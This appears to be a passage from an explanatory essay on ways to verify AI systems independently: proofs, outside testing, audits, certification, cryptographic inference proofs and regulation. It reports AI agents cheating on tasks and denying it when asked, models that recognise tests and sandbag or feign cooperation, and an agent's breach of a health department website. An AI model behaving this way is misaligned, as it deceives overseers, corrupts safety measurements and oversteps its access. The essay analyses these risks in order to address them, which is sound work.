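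OpenAI wrote in the email that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records or personal information. As with the maker that tests for a dangerous fault, the value of this statement depends on how thorough the review was. OpenAI offered to supply supporting evidence, and the agency's own staff confirmed the vulnerability, but they began looking for it only after OpenAI told them about it.

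Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, ABC News reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). His government now plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Laws starting in 2027 may require AI companies to report breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). A duty to report could have shortened the delay after OpenAI recorded the breach, but it would have done less about the weeks before, when the company may not have known.

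## Checks that do not depend on the maker's word

A law that makes companies report breaches still leaves each company to describe its own failures. Users who want more than the company's account need a validation tool, which checks an AI system or its output without relying on claims from the system or its maker. The available tools check very different things, and all of them require users to trust some other party.

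### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, too many for anyone to read, but by the next day people outside the company had certified it as correct.

They could do this because Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks the steps, and the result is the same whoever or whatever wrote them. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, based their confidence on four findings:

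1. The statement is right. Experts had vetted the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders wrote in other programming languages.

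Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland, who works at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product. The proof is public, and others got the same results with their own tools, so the verification doesn't depend on his checks alone.

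A proof checker is software, so Thompson's worry about compilers applies to it too. The remedy, which resembles Wheeler's, is to use several checkers, since those written by different people in different languages are unlikely to share a flaw. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that, assuming only standard set theory, they cannot accept a false proof. The Lean community ran the checks on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

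The first finding still depends on human judgement. For example, a programmer may prove that a sorting program always returns its list in increasing order, but forget to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would then pass. Belief in the Riemann proof therefore depends partly on trusting the experts who vetted one definition, but not on trusting Anthropic or Claude.

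Engineers can also prove that some software has certain properties. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud division uses the language to verify Cedar, which controls who may access what. Its engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then run the model and the real code on the same inputs to see whether they agree. They have therefore tested, but not proved, that the code customers use behaves like the model.

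Most everyday outputs can't be formally proved correct, because nobody has a formal definition of a correct diagnosis, a fair summary of a meeting or a good job candidate. Some can be compared with the facts later, as when a biopsy confirms a diagnosis. Others never can, such as a prediction that a rejected applicant would not have repaid a loan.

### Testing by outsiders

Outsiders can measure how often a system goes wrong, even where nobody can prove an answer right. Artificial Analysis does this for knowledge and abstention with AA-Omniscience. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers misuse and misbehaviour across nine risk areas, including bias. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result, so a developer cannot show only its best scores. One test measures how often AI agents cheat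 on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data. Readers therefore can't inspect the scenarios and have to trust the company's judgement about what counts as cheating. The 25 scenarios also can't cover everything an agent might do. If a kind of task makes up 2% of ordinary work, 25 scenarios picked at random would leave it out 60% of the time.

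A tester can also misread a score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but when the researchers checked each run, they found that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. Without those passes, the average fell to 26.1%. Earlier audits had found far less cheating, including one that found it in 3.4% of successful runs.

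Telling the models not to cheat helped, but eight still had passes that involved cheating under the strictest instructions, and for four models a stricter prompt increased cheating. Asking models afterwards whether they cheated is also no substitute for reading the record. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on similar tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

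Tests for bias can mislead too. In an older post on evaluation, Anthropic says some of its models scored 0 on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes with a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The team was pleased until one of the test's developers, who worked at the company, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and the team found that they were not. A customer who saw only the score would have had no reason to suspect this.

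### Models that recognise a test

More scenarios and closer reading will not help if a model behaves differently when someone is testing it. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability. Some then deliberately do worse in tests of dangerous abilities, or appear more cooperative than they are. In the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, car software similarly behaved differently during emissions tests than on the road, as Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) note in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*.

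The effect on a measured rate can be large. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 10% of ordinary runs but only 1% of runs it recognises as tests, and that recognises 80% of tests. Testers would measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

A bigger test would make this figure more precise without bringing it any closer to 10%.

The problem may be worse in newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested. The same model had the 0.8% cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. That low rate may be genuine, but the score alone cannot show whether the model detected that the scenarios were tests.

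Because models may recognise when they are being tested, one response is to watch them in ordinary use. O'Brien recommends strengthening safeguards after release and keeping models' written reasoning readable. But the company that runs a model usually holds the records of its use, so outsiders need the company's permission to see them.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A model that recognises a test may not say so, but its network could still contain that information. Researchers have made progress on tools that translate a network's internal activity into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools. His team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and has found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely.

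These tools don't rely on the model's own report, so they are a useful second source. However, their translations can be fluent and wrong. Researchers can test a tool on models with planted habits, but, as with introspection adapters, a tool that detects those habits may not detect others.

Outsiders also need access to the network. Only the maker of a closed model has it, so a customer who is told that the internal monitors found nothing has to take the maker's word for it. Several companies have given outside evaluators some access to models before release, but Apollo Research (2026), itself an evaluator, points out that this access is only voluntary.

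### Auditors with access to secrets

An auditor can go further than a tester by looking at the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as checking a developer's safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information, and proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited time, and the highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper finds that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on confidential records.

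Anthropic's dealings with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, show how much access matters. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had to rely solely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. That month, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

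In November METR published two further assessments after seeing extensive confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but readers cannot fully examine the basis for the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose which of them depended on redacted material. Readers therefore have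 to rely on METR's word for the conclusions instead of Anthropic's.

### Independence, access and cost

That makes METR's independence important, but SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

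The essay appeared in September, before METR's November reports. Those reports are some evidence that METR will disagree with Anthropic in public, although it disagreed about a warning threshold, not the level of risk. They don't answer the point about authority. An auditor the company can dismiss may hesitate to publish a damaging finding, and may not get access again if it does.

Funding raises a similar problem. Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt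 AI.

According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up embedded evaluation. No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Such sums may be available for checking the most advanced models, but probably not for every system that screens job applicants or reads X-rays.

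Deeper access also creates a security risk, because an auditor that holds a company's secrets becomes a target. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in one incident and probed its systems in another. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that few organisations can do rigorous, secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

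### Certification

Few customers will read an audit report, but a certificate condenses it into a signal they can use, as a safety rating does for cars. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues for certifying AI systems, drawing on the economist George Akerlof's account of a "market for lemons".

If buyers would pay $100 for a safe system and $50 for an unsafe one but can't tell them apart, they will offer about $75 when half the systems on sale are safe. A company that spends $80 on making its system safe then loses money and leaves the market, which lowers both the share of safe systems and the price buyers will offer. Voluntary disclosure may not stop this, because a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives critics and competitors a list of them, and a company that keeps quiet avoids this. An independent certificate would let buyers recognize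 a safe system and pay more for it.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to examine what happens when people use a system, not only how its model scores in tests. A hiring model might pass a fairness test and still do harm if managers consult it only for some applicants. They also want monitoring to continue after release. Aviation and medicine have systems for reporting accidents and side effects, but the United States has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures.

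This is a proposal, and the paper found no existing scheme that meets all its requirements. Its success would depend on who writes the standard. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 conference papers and concluded that people with the power to define trustworthiness shape what it means. For example, if a standard defined accuracy as agreement with past decisions, the prejudiced employer's model would qualify for certification.

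### Cryptographic proofs

An audit or certificate applies to a particular model, and a user who types a question into a website can't tell whether that model is the one answering. The provider might have switched to a cheaper one, or an attacker might have tampered with the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve that addresses this problem in three steps:

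1. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of model weights.
2. With each reply, the provider supplies a proof that the committed model produced it.
3. The user's computer checks the proof against the commitment, without needing the weights.

FlashProve uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. As Scaramuzza and colleagues explain, the prover first rewrites the computation as a long series of additions and multiplications:

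C(x, w) = y

Here x is the prompt, w the secret weights, y the reply and C the computation that produces y from x and w. A table lists the permitted inputs and outputs for steps that are not simple arithmetic, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The prover then encodes the whole computation as polynomials, and the verifier checks them at a few points.

Checking a few points is enough because two different polynomials of degree at most one million can have the same value at no more than one million points. A verifier who picks one point at random from 10¹⁹ possibilities therefore has at most a 1 in 10 trillion chance of missing the difference.

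Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives performance figures for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Checking a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) takes about 17 seconds. Producing proofs takes much more computing, with an overhead of about 72 times the normal amount on average and 94 times under the heaviest load.

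Users also have to trust the proof system. The FlashProve team used Lean to show that a valid proof from this system cannot support a false claim about which model replied. But the design exists as a paper, a Lean description and working code, and the team does not guarantee that all three match. Someone also has to check the Lean statements by hand.

Cheaper methods exist, but they need further assumptions. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare several:

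| Method | What the user has to accept |
|---|---|
| A full proof for every reply | The cost |
| Full proofs for a random sample of replies | A small number of substitutions may escape |
| Several parties run the model jointly and insert hidden test questions | The parties do not collude, and detection is a matter of probability |
| The model runs on secure hardware | The chip maker's design is sound |

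Checking a random sample of replies can often detect cheating with much less computation than checking them all. If a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of 10,000 replies, an auditor who demands proofs for 100 random ones will catch it 99.4% of the time. At FlashProve's average overhead, proving 1% of replies would add roughly 70% to the total computation, while proving all of them would multiply it by 72. But if the provider tampered with a single reply, the auditor would have only a 1% chance of finding it.

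Similar proofs can also cover a model's training and evaluation. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a way to prove which dataset a language model was trained on without revealing the data. Other researchers have built proofs that a fairness measure was calculated correctly, so a lender could publish verifiable approval rates for each group without revealing its model or its customers' data.

None of these proofs shows that an answer is true or a decision fair. If the owner of the white-dog classifier had committed to it, a perfect proof would confirm that this exact classifier had called the dog a cat. A fairness figure is also only as reliable as the data behind it, and a proof of where the data came from will not reveal that the employer who supplied the labels was prejudiced. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore treat proofs as evidence for auditors, who still have to decide whether the system complies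 with the rules. People who rely on a proof trust those who vouch for the data, the measure and the proof system instead of trusting the maker.

### What the law requires

Companies have adopted most of these checks voluntarily and can drop them. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places some binding duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and medicine. Providers must examine training data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

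Under the Act, providers assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit. An outside body must take part in assessing some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices that already need outside approval. Regulators can demand a provider's documentation and data, which gives the stated accuracy more weight than an advertisement. But unless a regulator checks, a bank that buys a credit-scoring system has only the seller's account of the system's biases.

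As passed, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, the date Papakonstantinou and colleagues give. A package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves the date to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, the seller of the credit-scoring system does not have to comply yet. Duties to report serious incidents already apply to the most powerful general-purpose models.

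International commitments are weaker. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026), the document sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.
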